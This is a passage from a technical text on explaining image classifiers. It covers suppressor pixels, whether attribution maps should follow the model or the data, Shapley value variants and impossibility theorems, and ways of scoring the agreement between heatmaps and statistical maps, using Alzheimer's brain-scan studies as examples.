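Shuffling a pixel's values and observing how a classifier responds shows only whether that classifier relies on the pixel. To test whether the pixel adds information in the data, one can compare new classifiers trained with and without it.

The tests put some pixels in the wrong row. They label exact copies redundant, although deleting all the copies would lose the information they share. Weichwald and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness (unrelated to the faithfulness of a map), which means that variables are independent only where the causal structure requires it. They argue that violations are unlikely in nature, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph come close to violating it. Testing whole regions instead of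 single pixels reduces the problem.

Exclusive-or pixels share a row with suppressors because both are uninformative alone but useful in combination with others. With only two pixels, one can distinguish the cases by checking whether the partner is informative by itself. The wall pixel's partner is, while neither pixel in an exclusive-or is. This test fails for mixtures such as the three-pixel example, where all three pixels look uninformative alone but only one is a suppressor.

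Both "no" columns also depend on not finding an association. A small dataset or a test that detects only linear relations can make an informative pixel look like a suppressor, and more data may move it to another row. Calling a highlighted region a suppressor therefore requires checking how strong an association the univariate test could have missed.

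## Deciding whether the map should follow the model or the data

A map that gives the wall pixel half the credit for "dog" describes the classifier accurately but is misleading about dogs. Researchers disagree about whether this makes it a bad map. Some hold that a map describes the classifier and should credit any pixel that affects its output. Others hold that people draw conclusions about the class from maps, so a pixel unrelated to the class should score zero.

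### The case for following the model

Sundararajan and colleagues built integrated gradients on axioms, properties that they think every attribution method should have. Their sensitivity axiom has two parts:

- (a) If an image and its reference differ in one pixel and the outputs differ, that pixel gets a non-zero score.
- (b) If the function doesn't depend on a pixel at all, that pixel gets a score of zero.

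Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires that any two networks that compute the same function get the same map. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that the scores may otherwise carry information about the network's architecture. None of these axioms involves class labels or a dataset.

Under part (a), the suppressor, which is the wall pixel, must get credit whether or not it is associated with dogs. The image of the dog in dim light, (0.5, −0.5), and the reference, (0.5, 0), differ only in that pixel, and the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ outputs 1 for the image and 0.5 for the reference.

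Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional Shapley values on causal grounds. SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, had been justified by conditional expectations and used unconditional, interventional ones only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right definition and that attempts to improve on it are flawed. When someone edits one pixel of an image file, the other pixels stay as they were, so the pixel's usual correlations with them don't affect the classifier's output. Anyone can check a claim about the effect of an edit by running the classifier on the edited file.

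### The case for following the data

Haufe and colleagues (2026) start from how people use maps. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may then mistake it for a risk factor. Or suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex as evidence about job performance, or to remove the effect of sex from other features. A regulator needs to know which, but a high attribution score is consistent with both.

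They therefore ask for the statistical association property. A method $e$ has it if any "(statistically significant) non-zero importance attribution" to a single feature $x_j$ indicates that this feature is statistically associated with the target $y$:

$$\text{“}e_j \text{ indicates importance”} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

The property requires any pixel with a nonzero attribution to be statistically associated with the true label, not the classifier's output. A method that gives every pixel zero would also have the property, and Haufe and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. The property also allows a map to highlight shortcuts. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) use the example of a litter box. It is associated with cats in photographs, but they would still want a meaningful map of "cat" to leave it out. They list meaningfulness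 separately from alignment, which is whether the explanation reflects how the model made its prediction.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means to say that a model "uses" a feature. In the two-pixel example, the output equals the class in every image that can occur, so the output is statistically independent of the wall pixel. The output changes with the wall pixel only if someone changes that pixel and leaves the fur pixel alone, whereas a change in lighting always affects both.

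No method can satisfy sensitivity (a) for every reference and also have the association property, because the wall pixel's score must be nonzero under the first and zero under the second. Haufe and colleagues seem to go too far, though, in treating the association property as necessary for every purpose. Their list of users includes a developer who wants to find every feature the model uses in order to drop the rest. A map with the association property would give the wall pixel a score of zero, so the developer would drop it and accuracy would fall.

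### A duplicated pixel

Shapley values can serve either view, depending on what "hidden" means. The output when only the pixels in $S$ are visible is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for hidden pixels drawn without looking at the visible ones. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, let both average zero, and let the classifier be $f = x_1$, which never reads the copy. For an image in which both pixels are 1:

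| Visible | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are 1 for pixel 1 and 0 for pixel 2, because only pixel 1 raises the output. The conditional values are 0.5 each, because knowing either pixel's value reveals the other's. Whichever pixel is added first therefore gets credit for the whole increase, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally. This equal split follows from the symmetry axiom, which *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes as covering features "identically informative of the model's prediction". But it violates sensitivity (b), which requires pixel 2 to get 0 because the function doesn't depend on it.

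An inexact copy also receives credit. If the two pixels are normally distributed with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the conditional values at (1, 1) are $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. A neighbouring pixel with a correlation of 0.9 therefore gets 0.45, although the classifier does not use it. On a photograph, conditional values would spread credit from every pixel the classifier uses to the pixels around it.

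Chen and colleagues think both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on the application. They tested this on the cases of the loan applicant and the biologist. For loans, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the interventional value is

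$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

which is exactly how much the output falls when feature $i$ goes to its average. It does confirm that the interventional value answers the applicant's question about the bank's model.

The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model whose penalty tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. But interventional values did about as well once the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. A biologist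 who wants attributions that follow the data can therefore change the model instead of the attribution method.

Crediting unused features could also reveal that a model uses substitutes for race or sex. For example, in a model that predicts deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, body mass index gets conditional credit even though it isn't an input. Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary correlation analysis can also reveal such substitutes.

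The dispute is still open. Chen and colleagues think that following the model is best for most uses of explanation methods. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an "ongoing debate", while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version "has become standard". Both papers are about estimating conditional values, so they may not represent the field.

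Conditional expectations are hard to estimate for images. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no two images in a dataset share a value at any pixel, and one estimates the conditional expectation by averaging over the images that match the visible pixels. Any single visible pixel then matches only the image being explained, so the estimate equals $f(x)$ and all pixels receive equal attribution whatever the classifier does. Real estimators smooth over similar images, which avoids this extreme but makes the map depend on the smoothing.

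Interventional values, by contrast, require the classifier's output for images such as (1, 0), which never occur when one pixel copies the other, and the classifier was not trained to give sensible outputs for them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the output by the probability density of the image, so that impossible images contribute nothing. This method guarantees a zero score only to a pixel that affects neither the output nor the density. The unused copy affects the density, so it can still get credit.

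### Conditional values and the suppressor

Conditional values take the data into account, but they don't have the association property. The wall pixel's share was about 0.27 for the dog in dim light, and the formula of Wilming and colleagues gives it a larger share in darker pictures. With the lighting at −2, the image is (−1, −2), and the fur alone suggests a cat. The expected output is −0.76 when only the fur is visible and 1 when both pixels are, so the wall pixel receives 0.88 and the fur pixel 0.12.

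*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how badly conditional values can mislead. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading, and breakfast is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Yet the conditional value of a large breakfast is negative, as if it protected against diabetes, because the meal accounts for part of a high reading and so makes diabetes a less likely cause.

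Conditional Shapley values therefore violate sensitivity (b) for the copied pixel and the association property for the wall. They are "true to the data" in how they treat redundant pixels, but they can still credit pixels that are not associated with the class.

### What the association property does to exclusive-or

When the class is the exclusive-or of two pixels, neither pixel on its own is associated with the class, so a method with the association property cannot credit either one. It must return a blank map even for a perfect classifier. People use deep networks rather than linear models for this kind of problem.

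The researchers who proposed the property have given two replies. One is in the benchmark with T and L shapes, where Clark and colleagues count a feature as important if it is associated with the target "or is associated to it by construction". The added clause lets the exclusive-or shapes count. This works because they built the images themselves, but it does not help with photographs whose construction nobody knows.

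Martin and Haufe concede the point more openly, under the heading "Univariate importance is insufficient". (Their example uses pixel values of 0 and 1, for which each pixel is associated with the product, but it works with −1 and +1.) Requiring association with the class given some other pixels would include the exclusive-or pixels, but it would also readmit the wall pixel, which gives a good deal of information about the class once the fur is known.

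Their solution, cc-Shapley, separates the two cases with causal knowledge. It computes Shapley values for the class itself, and instead of observing the other features it sets them by intervention:

$$I_{\text{do}(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(S)] - E[Y \mid \text{do}(S)]$$

Observing a dark fur pixel gives information about the lighting, which links the wall to the class. Setting the fur pixel by hand removes its dependence on both the lighting and the animal, so the link disappears and the wall pixel gets 0. In the exclusive-or example, the pixels cause the label, so intervening on one leaves the other's effect intact, and two light pixels get 0.5 each.

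These scores for exclusive-or pixels violate the association property as Haufe and colleagues word it. Martin and Haufe prove a version based on the causal graph, in which a feature scores zero if no open causal or confounding path connects it to the class. The two versions agree unless effects cancel exactly, as they do in exclusive-or. Their method requires that graph, and each variable must mean the same thing in every example, which they say is typically untrue of images. The conflict can therefore be resolved in principle, but there is no working method for photographs.

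### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Those who want a map to follow the model face a difficulty of their own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether the scores reveal how the output responds when someone changes a pixel a little. Fix an image, a pixel, a range of small changes and two possible responses, say rising and falling. A user sees the map and has to say which of the two the model shows. Under the conditions below, the worst-case probabilities satisfy

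$$P(\text{“rising”} \mid \text{rising}) + P(\text{“falling”} \mid \text{falling}) \le 1$$

A coin toss, made without looking at the map, already reaches 1. The theorem has these conditions:

- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the reference images.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the score that its own function would get alone.
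- The reference values of the pixel lie, at least some of the time, outside the range of small changes.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either way inside the range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size with ReLUs meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values are complete and linear. Conditional Shapley values fail the linearity condition when pixels are correlated, as in the duplicated-pixel example.

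A classifier with one pixel shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the pixel is 0.8, the reference is black, and the range is 0.7 to 0.9. Three models all output 0 for black and 1 at 0.8, but across the range the output of one rises, another falls, and the third stays flat. Completeness gives the pixel a score of 1 in all three. A fourth model that outputs 1 everywhere is also flat across the range, but its score is 0. The score depends only on the outputs at black and at 0.8, so it can't show whether the output rises, falls or stays flat across the range.

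The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, or to the gradient if the changes are small enough. It also doesn't show that the scores are wrong as shares of a difference in output. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues make.

A worst case over all possible models may not apply to the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of three image collections (MNIST, clothing and small colour photographs) and changed single pixels by up to 10 per cent of their range. They then tried to infer from the maps which direction of change raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing, although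 the last three, which are local methods, sometimes did much better on tabular data. This is strong evidence against reading single-pixel scores as predictions of how small changes affect the output. It is less relevant to a bright region covering a watermark, which an investigator would normally remove altogether.

They advise stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test detects such an effect over 90 per cent of the time and never gives a false positive. This guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.

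*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. A ranking is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair. When pixel 2 duplicates pixel 1, the classifiers $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ make identical predictions on the data. A faithful ranking puts pixel 1 first for $f = x_1$ and pixel 2 first for $f = x_2$, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Interventional values are therefore not stable. Conditional values are stable here, but they leave the two pixels tied, so the ranking is not complete.

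### Scores taken from the data distribution

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, want the model's predictions explained without any artificial images. By their definition, a score is valid only if the distribution of the data supports it, which rules out LIME's random copies and the mixed images behind interventional Shapley values. Their method, DFAX, runs the classifier over a dataset once and sorts the images by predicted class. For each pixel of the image under study, it then asks how common that pixel's value is among images with the same prediction and how common it is among all the rest:

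$$I_j(x) = p_j(x_j \mid \text{same prediction}) - p_j(x_j \mid \text{other predictions})$$

The densities $p_j$ come from kernel density estimation, which turns the observed values into a smooth curve. A positive score means the value is more typical of the predicted class than of the other classes.

With the always-correct classifier $x_1 - x_2$, the wall pixel scores 0 because it has the same distribution for dogs and cats. For the dog in dim light, exact densities give the fur pixel a score of $0.35 - 0.13 = 0.22$. Exclusive-or pixels score 0 because the method evaluates one pixel at a time, and duplicated pixels score the same even if the classifier uses only one of them. These results are expected of a statistical map computed for a single image. Li and Ting point out that with true labels in place of predictions, the method describes the classes without any classifier.

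Scores computed from predictions can be misleading if the classifier is inaccurate. Suppose the classifier uses only the sign of the fur pixel, and take a dog in very bright light, (2.5, 1.5). A wall that bright occurs only in images this classifier calls "dog", because the same light brightens the fur. The wall pixel therefore scores about 0.26 and the fur pixel 0.13, even though the classifier ignores the wall and the wall is unrelated to the class. Rescaling the pixels to equal variance, as Li and Ting do, reduces the difference but doesn't eliminate it.

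Two classifiers that give the same labels to every horse picture in a collection get the same DFAX map, even if only one would fail without the source tag. Li and Ting argue that a model's behaviour outside its usual data has little practical importance, but this is hard to accept for shortcuts, because the worry is what happens when those data change.

### Which standard each purpose needs

People disagree less about whether a map should follow the model or the data once they have decided what the map is for. Some purposes require it to follow both, and then measuring the two separately is safer than combining them into one score.

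| Purpose | Standard the map needs | Risk of using the other standard |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a camera fault or a removed object would do to the output | Model, with the alteration stated | A redundant pixel gets credit although losing it changes nothing |
| Drop inputs the classifier doesn't use | Model | The developer drops a suppressor and accuracy falls |
| Tell a rejected applicant what would change the decision | Model | The applicant changes a feature the model never reads |
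| Find where a disease leaves traces | Data, for pixels alone and in combination | Suppressors look like traces, and redundant traces go missing |
| Decide whether to trust one diagnosis | Both | The tissue is suspicious but unused, or used but unrelated to the disease |
| Find a shortcut | Both, plus data from elsewhere | A tag in the data may be unused, and a highlighted region may only cancel noise |
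| Check the role of a protected attribute | Both | Correcting for the attribute looks the same as using it as evidence |
| Choose a treatment that changes the real outcome | Neither is enough; this needs causal knowledge | The treatment changes a symptom, and with it the output, but not the disease |

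## Scoring the agreement between an attribution map and a statistical map

Researchers often compare an attribution map with a statistical map by printing them side by side. *Deep learning detection of informative features in tau PET* does this with brain scans that show deposits of the protein tau. It places the heatmap of a network that recognises Alzheimer's disease beside a map of the voxels where patients have more tau than healthy people, and the caption describes the regions as similar. A numerical score would be more useful, but it depends on how researchers prepare the maps, and it means little unless they compare it with the score of a map made without the classifier.

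### Preparing the two maps

Both maps must be on the same grid. In *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) trained networks on scans that they had only shifted and rotated to fit a template. They then computed the finer warp from each scan to a standard brain and applied it to the scan's heatmap, so that a given voxel corresponded to roughly the same place in the brain in every heatmap. If the grids differ in resolution, the comparison should use the coarser one. For a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map, this means averaging the statistical map within each of the same 49 cells.

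A statistical map describes a whole dataset, so people usually average the attribution maps of many aligned images before comparing them with it. Leonardsen and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of the 697 patients their networks had recognised correctly. Scoring each image's map separately is also possible and shows how much the agreement varies between images.

A pixel's sign can mean different things in the two maps. Suppose a pixel is usually dark in eights and bright in threes. Its correlation with the label "eight" is negative, and so is its gradient in a good classifier, since brightening the pixel lowers the score for "eight". But with the average image as reference, its integrated-gradients score for a typical eight is positive, because the gradient and the pixel's difference from the reference are both negative. A signed comparison would treat this as a disagreement. Comparing absolute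 attribution scores with an unsigned statistic such as $r^2$, $F$ or mutual information is safer.

A blur applied to both maps to allow for registration errors should be about as wide as those errors are expected to be. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compare predictions of where people look in a photograph with recordings of their eye movements. They blur the recordings by one degree of visual angle, a conventional width that allows for the eye tracker's measurement error.

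Some measures also need a threshold to divide each map into marked and unmarked pixels. A simple rule is to mark as many pixels in the attribution map as the reference region contains. Anyone who instead tries several widths and thresholds and keeps the best score has to correct for that search.

### Five measures of agreement

Let $a_i \ge 0$ be the attribution score of pixel $i$ and $s_i$ its statistical score. The reference region $R$ is the set of pixels where the statistical map passes its threshold, and $M$ is the set of pixels marked in the attribution map.

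Rank correlation replaces every score by its rank and correlates the ranks:

$$r_s = \frac{\text{Cov}[\text{rank}(a), \text{rank}(s)]}{\text{SD}[\text{rank}(a)]\ \text{SD}[\text{rank}(s)]}$$

Rank correlation is high when both maps put the pixels in a similar order, so it doesn't matter whether the statistical map shows $|r|$ or $r^2$. But faint pixels count as much as bright ones, so if most of the image is nearly blank in both maps, the meaningless order of those pixels can outweigh the rest. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves and gives the peaks more weight.

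Dice overlap compares the two marked areas:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|M \cap R|}{|M| + |R|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas. *Critical‐Network Lesion‐Symptom Mapping* explains that it balances precision, the share of marked voxels that lie in the region, against coverage, the share of the region that the map marks. Marking every voxel gives full coverage but poor precision, and marking only one correct voxel gives full precision but poor coverage.

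The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, needs a threshold only for the statistical map. It is the probability that a random pixel inside the region scores higher than a random pixel outside it, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(a_i > a_j) + \tfrac12 P(a_i = a_j), \qquad i \in R,\ j \notin R$$

Bylinskii and colleagues show that a map's AUC depends mostly on its brightest parts, and that low values spread over the rest of the image lower the score only slightly.

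The share of attribution mass is the part of the total score that falls inside the region:

$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This measure favours concentrated maps. It doesn't require the map to cover the whole region, so a single bright pixel inside the region is enough for a perfect score.

Earth mover's distance treats each map as a pile of sand with a total of 1 and finds the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

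$$\text{EMD} = \min_{f \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = s_j$$

Here $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. A lower score means closer agreement. Unlike the other four measures, this one gives a better score when the attribution is off by a few pixels than when it is off by many.

A row of ten pixels is enough to show the differences. The reference region is pixels 3 and 4. In each attribution map, marked pixels score 1 and the others score 0.

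| Pixels marked | Rank correlation | Dice | AUC | Mass inside | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 6.0 |
| All ten | Undefined | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.6 |

Only earth mover's distance gives different scores to a map that misses narrowly and one that misses by a wide margin. It also ranks the narrow miss above a map that marks everything, while Dice reverses that order.

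Measures disagree on real heatmaps too. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on scans prepared in eight ways and compared their heatmaps with those of a reference network. Heatmaps from one set of black-and-white scans of the whole head had an earth mover's distance of 0.50 from the reference and a correlation of 0.08 with it. For a set of black-and-white scans of the brain alone, the distance was 1.01 and the correlation was 0.51. The whole-head heatmaps therefore matched the reference better by earth mover's distance but much worse by correlation. A researcher who computes several measures and reports only the most favorable one can overstate how well two maps agree.

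### What a random map would score

Suppose the reference region covers a fraction $q$ of the pixels and a map marks a fraction $p$ at random. The expected overlap is $pq$, so the expected Dice is

$$\text{Dice}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

A map that marks a fraction $p$ of the pixels at random has an expected Dice score of about $2pq/(p+q)$ against a reference region that covers a fraction $q$ of the image. This score always rises with $p$. If the region covers 10 per cent of the image, the score is 0.10 when the map marks 10 per cent of the pixels and 0.18 when it marks all of them. Choosing the threshold that maximises Dice therefore gives even an uninformative map at least $2q/(1+q)$, if one of the available thresholds marks every pixel. For a region that covers 30 per cent of the image, this minimum is 0.46.

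A random map has an expected AUC of 0.5 and an expected rank correlation of 0. Its expected mass inside the region is $q$, so larger regions collect more mass. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) saw this in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, where the relevance summed over each area of a brain atlas closely followed the area's size. They therefore also divided each sum by the number of voxels in the area. They also divided a patient's relevance in each area by the average for healthy people, which removes patterns that the heatmaps show in any brain.

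These levels hold only if the random map's scores could fall anywhere. For example, a heatmap of a brain scan might have random scores inside the brain and zeros in the air around it. If the brain fills a third of the scan and the reference region covers a tenth of the brain, the heatmap's AUC is 0.84 over the whole scan but 0.5 over the brain alone. The calculation therefore has to exclude the air, like the permanently black corners of MNIST images.

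### Why neighbouring pixels are not independent samples

Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same score within each map, so a significance test that treats pixels as independent overstates the evidence that two maps are related. The correlation between two unrelated maps of $N$ independent pixels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. This is 0.036 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so a correlation of 0.2 would be overwhelming evidence of a relationship if the pixels were independent. If the maps contain only as much independent information as 49 blocks, the standard deviation is 0.14, and unrelated maps will often reach 0.2. Doubling the resolution of both maps would quadruple $N$ and shrink the test's p-value without adding any evidence.

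*Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* makes the same point about brain maps. The ordinary p-value of a correlation between two maps can't be interpreted because the number of voxels is fairly arbitrary, though the correlation can be. Smoothness also affects Dice. If the reference is one compact patch and the control map is another of the same size in a random place, Dice will usually be 0 and occasionally close to 1. The average stays near the chance level, but a single high value is weak evidence that an attribution map agrees with the reference.

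The remedy is to compare the observed score with the scores of equally smooth random maps. For a photograph, one can make such a map by taking the Fourier transform of the attribution map, which describes it as a sum of waves, then shifting each wave at random without changing its strength and adding the waves up again. The result has the same mixture of coarse and fine structure, but its peaks are in different places. One repeats this a thousand times and counts how many random maps agree with the statistical map at least as well as the original attribution map does.

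*Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (Koussis, Pang and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this for the folded surface of the brain and tests it on pairs of simulated maps with no true relation. At a significance level of 5 per cent, a method should flag about 5 per cent of such pairs as related. For the smoothest maps in the test, the new method flagged 5.2 per cent, while two established methods flagged 12.3 and 36.3 per cent. The three methods also gave different p-values (0.39, 0.062 and 0.008) for the correlation between a real map of gene activity and a real map of brain function. True relations between very smooth maps are also hard to detect, so even a good null method will often miss them.

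### Control maps for centred and conspicuous objects

Random maps of equal smoothness can peak anywhere in the image. But photographers put objects in the middle, so informative pixels tend to be there too, and any map that favours the centre agrees with them. For example, if the reference region is 78 pixels of an MNIST image (about 10 per cent), all within the central 20 by 20 square, a map that marks the whole square has a Dice score of 0.33, about three times the 0.10 one might take for chance.

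Bylinskii and colleagues measured this effect for eye movements. On 300 photographs, a blob in the centre of the frame predicted where people looked with an AUC of 0.78. One person's eye movements predicted those of the others only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.80. A prediction made for a different photograph still reached 0.68. One correction is to take the comparison pixels from places where people looked in other photographs. Most of these places are also near the centre, so the blob's AUC falls to 0.51. The same correction works for attribution maps scored one image at a time, with comparison pixels drawn from the informative regions of other images.

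A separate check is to score an edge filter and the raw image against the statistical map, which shows how much agreement image structure alone can produce. A pixel can carry class information only if it varies between images, and in aligned images pixels vary most where outlines and bright parts are present in some images and absent in others. Any map that copies the strokes of a digit or the folds of a brain will therefore agree to some extent with a map of informative pixels. If the edge filter scores as well as the attribution map, the attribution map's agreement is not evidence that training contributed to it.

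Each control needs the same averaging, blurring and thresholds as the attribution map. The attribution map should match the statistical map better than the best control does. Beating uniform random noise is almost worthless as evidence because almost any smooth, centred picture can do that.

### Alzheimer's heatmaps and 77 studies of tissue loss

In their comparison, Wang and colleagues used the map built from 77 morphometry studies as the reference. They trained three-dimensional convolutional networks on 502 brain scans to tell patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. A later paper on the work, *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025), reports that there were 250 patients and 252 healthy people, and that the best of five network designs reached 87.25 per cent accuracy in cross-validation.

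The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The best Dice overlap with the reference was 0.550 for integrated gradients, 0.540 for guided Grad-CAM and 0.502 for layer-wise relevance propagation. For comparison, a map of the weights of a linear support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, reached 0.479.

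The 2022 study also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against coverage as the threshold changes. The chance level for this area is the fraction $q$ rather than 0.5. The study describes guided Grad-CAM as the best method on this measure in its main text, but in the supplement's table guided Grad-CAM scores 0.509 and integrated gradients scores 0.530.

Wang and colleagues combined 17 levels of smoothing with 50 thresholds to make 850 binary maps, then searched them for the best match with the reference itself. Neighbouring settings give similar maps, so this is far fewer than 850 independent attempts, but the best score still overestimates how well the heatmap agrees with the reference. The study also has no random maps or edge filters to show how high such a search can score without a trained network. Marking every voxel would score 0.55 if the reference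 covered 38 per cent of the voxels counted. The reference probably covers much less, but the score such a search would reach by chance is still higher than the chance score at a fixed threshold. One could repeat the search for every control map and compare the best scores, or choose the settings on half of the 77 studies and score the heatmap on the other half.

The ranking of the methods is less affected, because all of them went through the same search. Still, the difference between 0.550 and 0.540 is weak grounds for preferring one method over another.

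The comparison with the support-vector machine is also doubtful because its weights may be large at suppressors, where a map of tissue loss should be blank. The heatmaps could therefore score higher than the weights even if the support-vector machine had learned just as much about the disease. A fairer comparison would first convert the weights to a pattern.

The 2025 account reports a Dice of 0.363 for the support-vector machine and now describes its map as one of "activation patterns". The figures for the networks are unchanged. One would expect the pattern to match a statistical map better than the weights did, but it matched worse. Perhaps the pattern shows the general shrinkage of the brain, which affects voxels far from those that many studies report. If so, a more accurate picture of the data got a lower score, and Dice against this reference is a poor guide to which map is right.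 Wang and colleagues take the gap as a sign that deep networks learn more meaningful features than linear models. Supporting that claim would also require patterns for the networks, which can be computed from their outputs.

### Heatmaps from random weights and random images

Leonardsen and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale and added the missing controls. They trained networks to distinguish 854 patients with various forms of dementia from 854 healthy people matched for age, sex and scanning site, and made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Their reference map combines 394 experiments from 124 articles. As controls, they made three more sets of heatmaps that should be unrelated to dementia. The first came from feeding the dementia networks random noise with the same mean and spread as a scan. The second came from a network with random weights, a control that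 can also test whether a map reflects the trained model at all. The third came from a network trained to recognise a person's sex.

They also tested whether the dementia networks relied on the highlighted places. In each of 20 rounds, they replaced a 15 by 15 by 15 voxel cube around the highest-scoring voxel with noise, recorded the new output, and moved on to the next place. The output for these patients started at 0.89 on average.

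| Heatmaps from | Correlation with the reference | Average fall in the dementia output |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia networks | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex classifier | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Random weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Dementia networks given noise | 0.12 | −0.001 |

A network that had learned nothing reached a correlation of 0.40 with a map of dementia, a score that would look respectable in a paper that reported nothing else. The shape of the brain, passed through the attribution method, is evidently enough to produce it. The dementia networks reached 0.64, and only the difference between the two scores can be attributed to what they learned.

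Dice tells a similar story. Leonardsen and colleagues marked the same percentage of voxels in the heatmap and the reference, and raised the threshold step by step. For unrelated maps the expected Dice equals the share of voxels still marked, so it has to fall as the threshold rises. It did so for all three controls, while for the dementia heatmaps it levelled off. (The formula printed in the article lacks the factor 2, without which identical maps would score only 0.5.)

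Leonardsen and colleagues admit that the masking result is less surprising than it looks, because regions highlighted in a heatmap from the dementia networks are almost bound to matter more to those networks than regions highlighted for another task. They also found it odd that the hippocampus, which features in most similar studies, was not among the regions with the most relevance. They suspect that the networks detect shrinkage by the gaps around a structure and that the method assigns relevance to those gaps, which would mean the map is not accurate to the voxel. The heatmaps of patients whom the networks wrongly classified as healthy looked just like those of healthy people, so these errors could not be detected from the good average agreement.

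### What high and low agreement permit one to conclude

If an attribution map agrees with a statistical map clearly better than all its controls do, we can conclude that its scores tend to fall where the classes differ, and that neither brightness, position nor smoothness explains this. If the statistical map comes from scans of people outside the training set, the differences are also not specific to that set.

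Even when the two maps agree, the classifier may rely on those regions for a different reason than expected. Tinauer and colleagues took skull-stripped scans, from which software had removed everything but the brain, and converted them to black-and-white images without the contrast between grey and white matter. Accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent, and the heatmaps highlighted the contours that skull-stripping leaves around the brain. Tissue loss also moves those contours, so a heatmap that follows them could overlap with a map of tissue loss even if the network depends on a by-product of the software.

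An attribution map can also score high when the classifier relies on a small region outside the reference. Suppose the reference covers 10 per cent of an image, and the attribution map marks nine tenths of that area plus a source tag that covers another 1 per cent of the image. Dice is 0.90, but the classifier may still depend entirely on the tag, so the regions outside the overlap need to be checked as well as the score.

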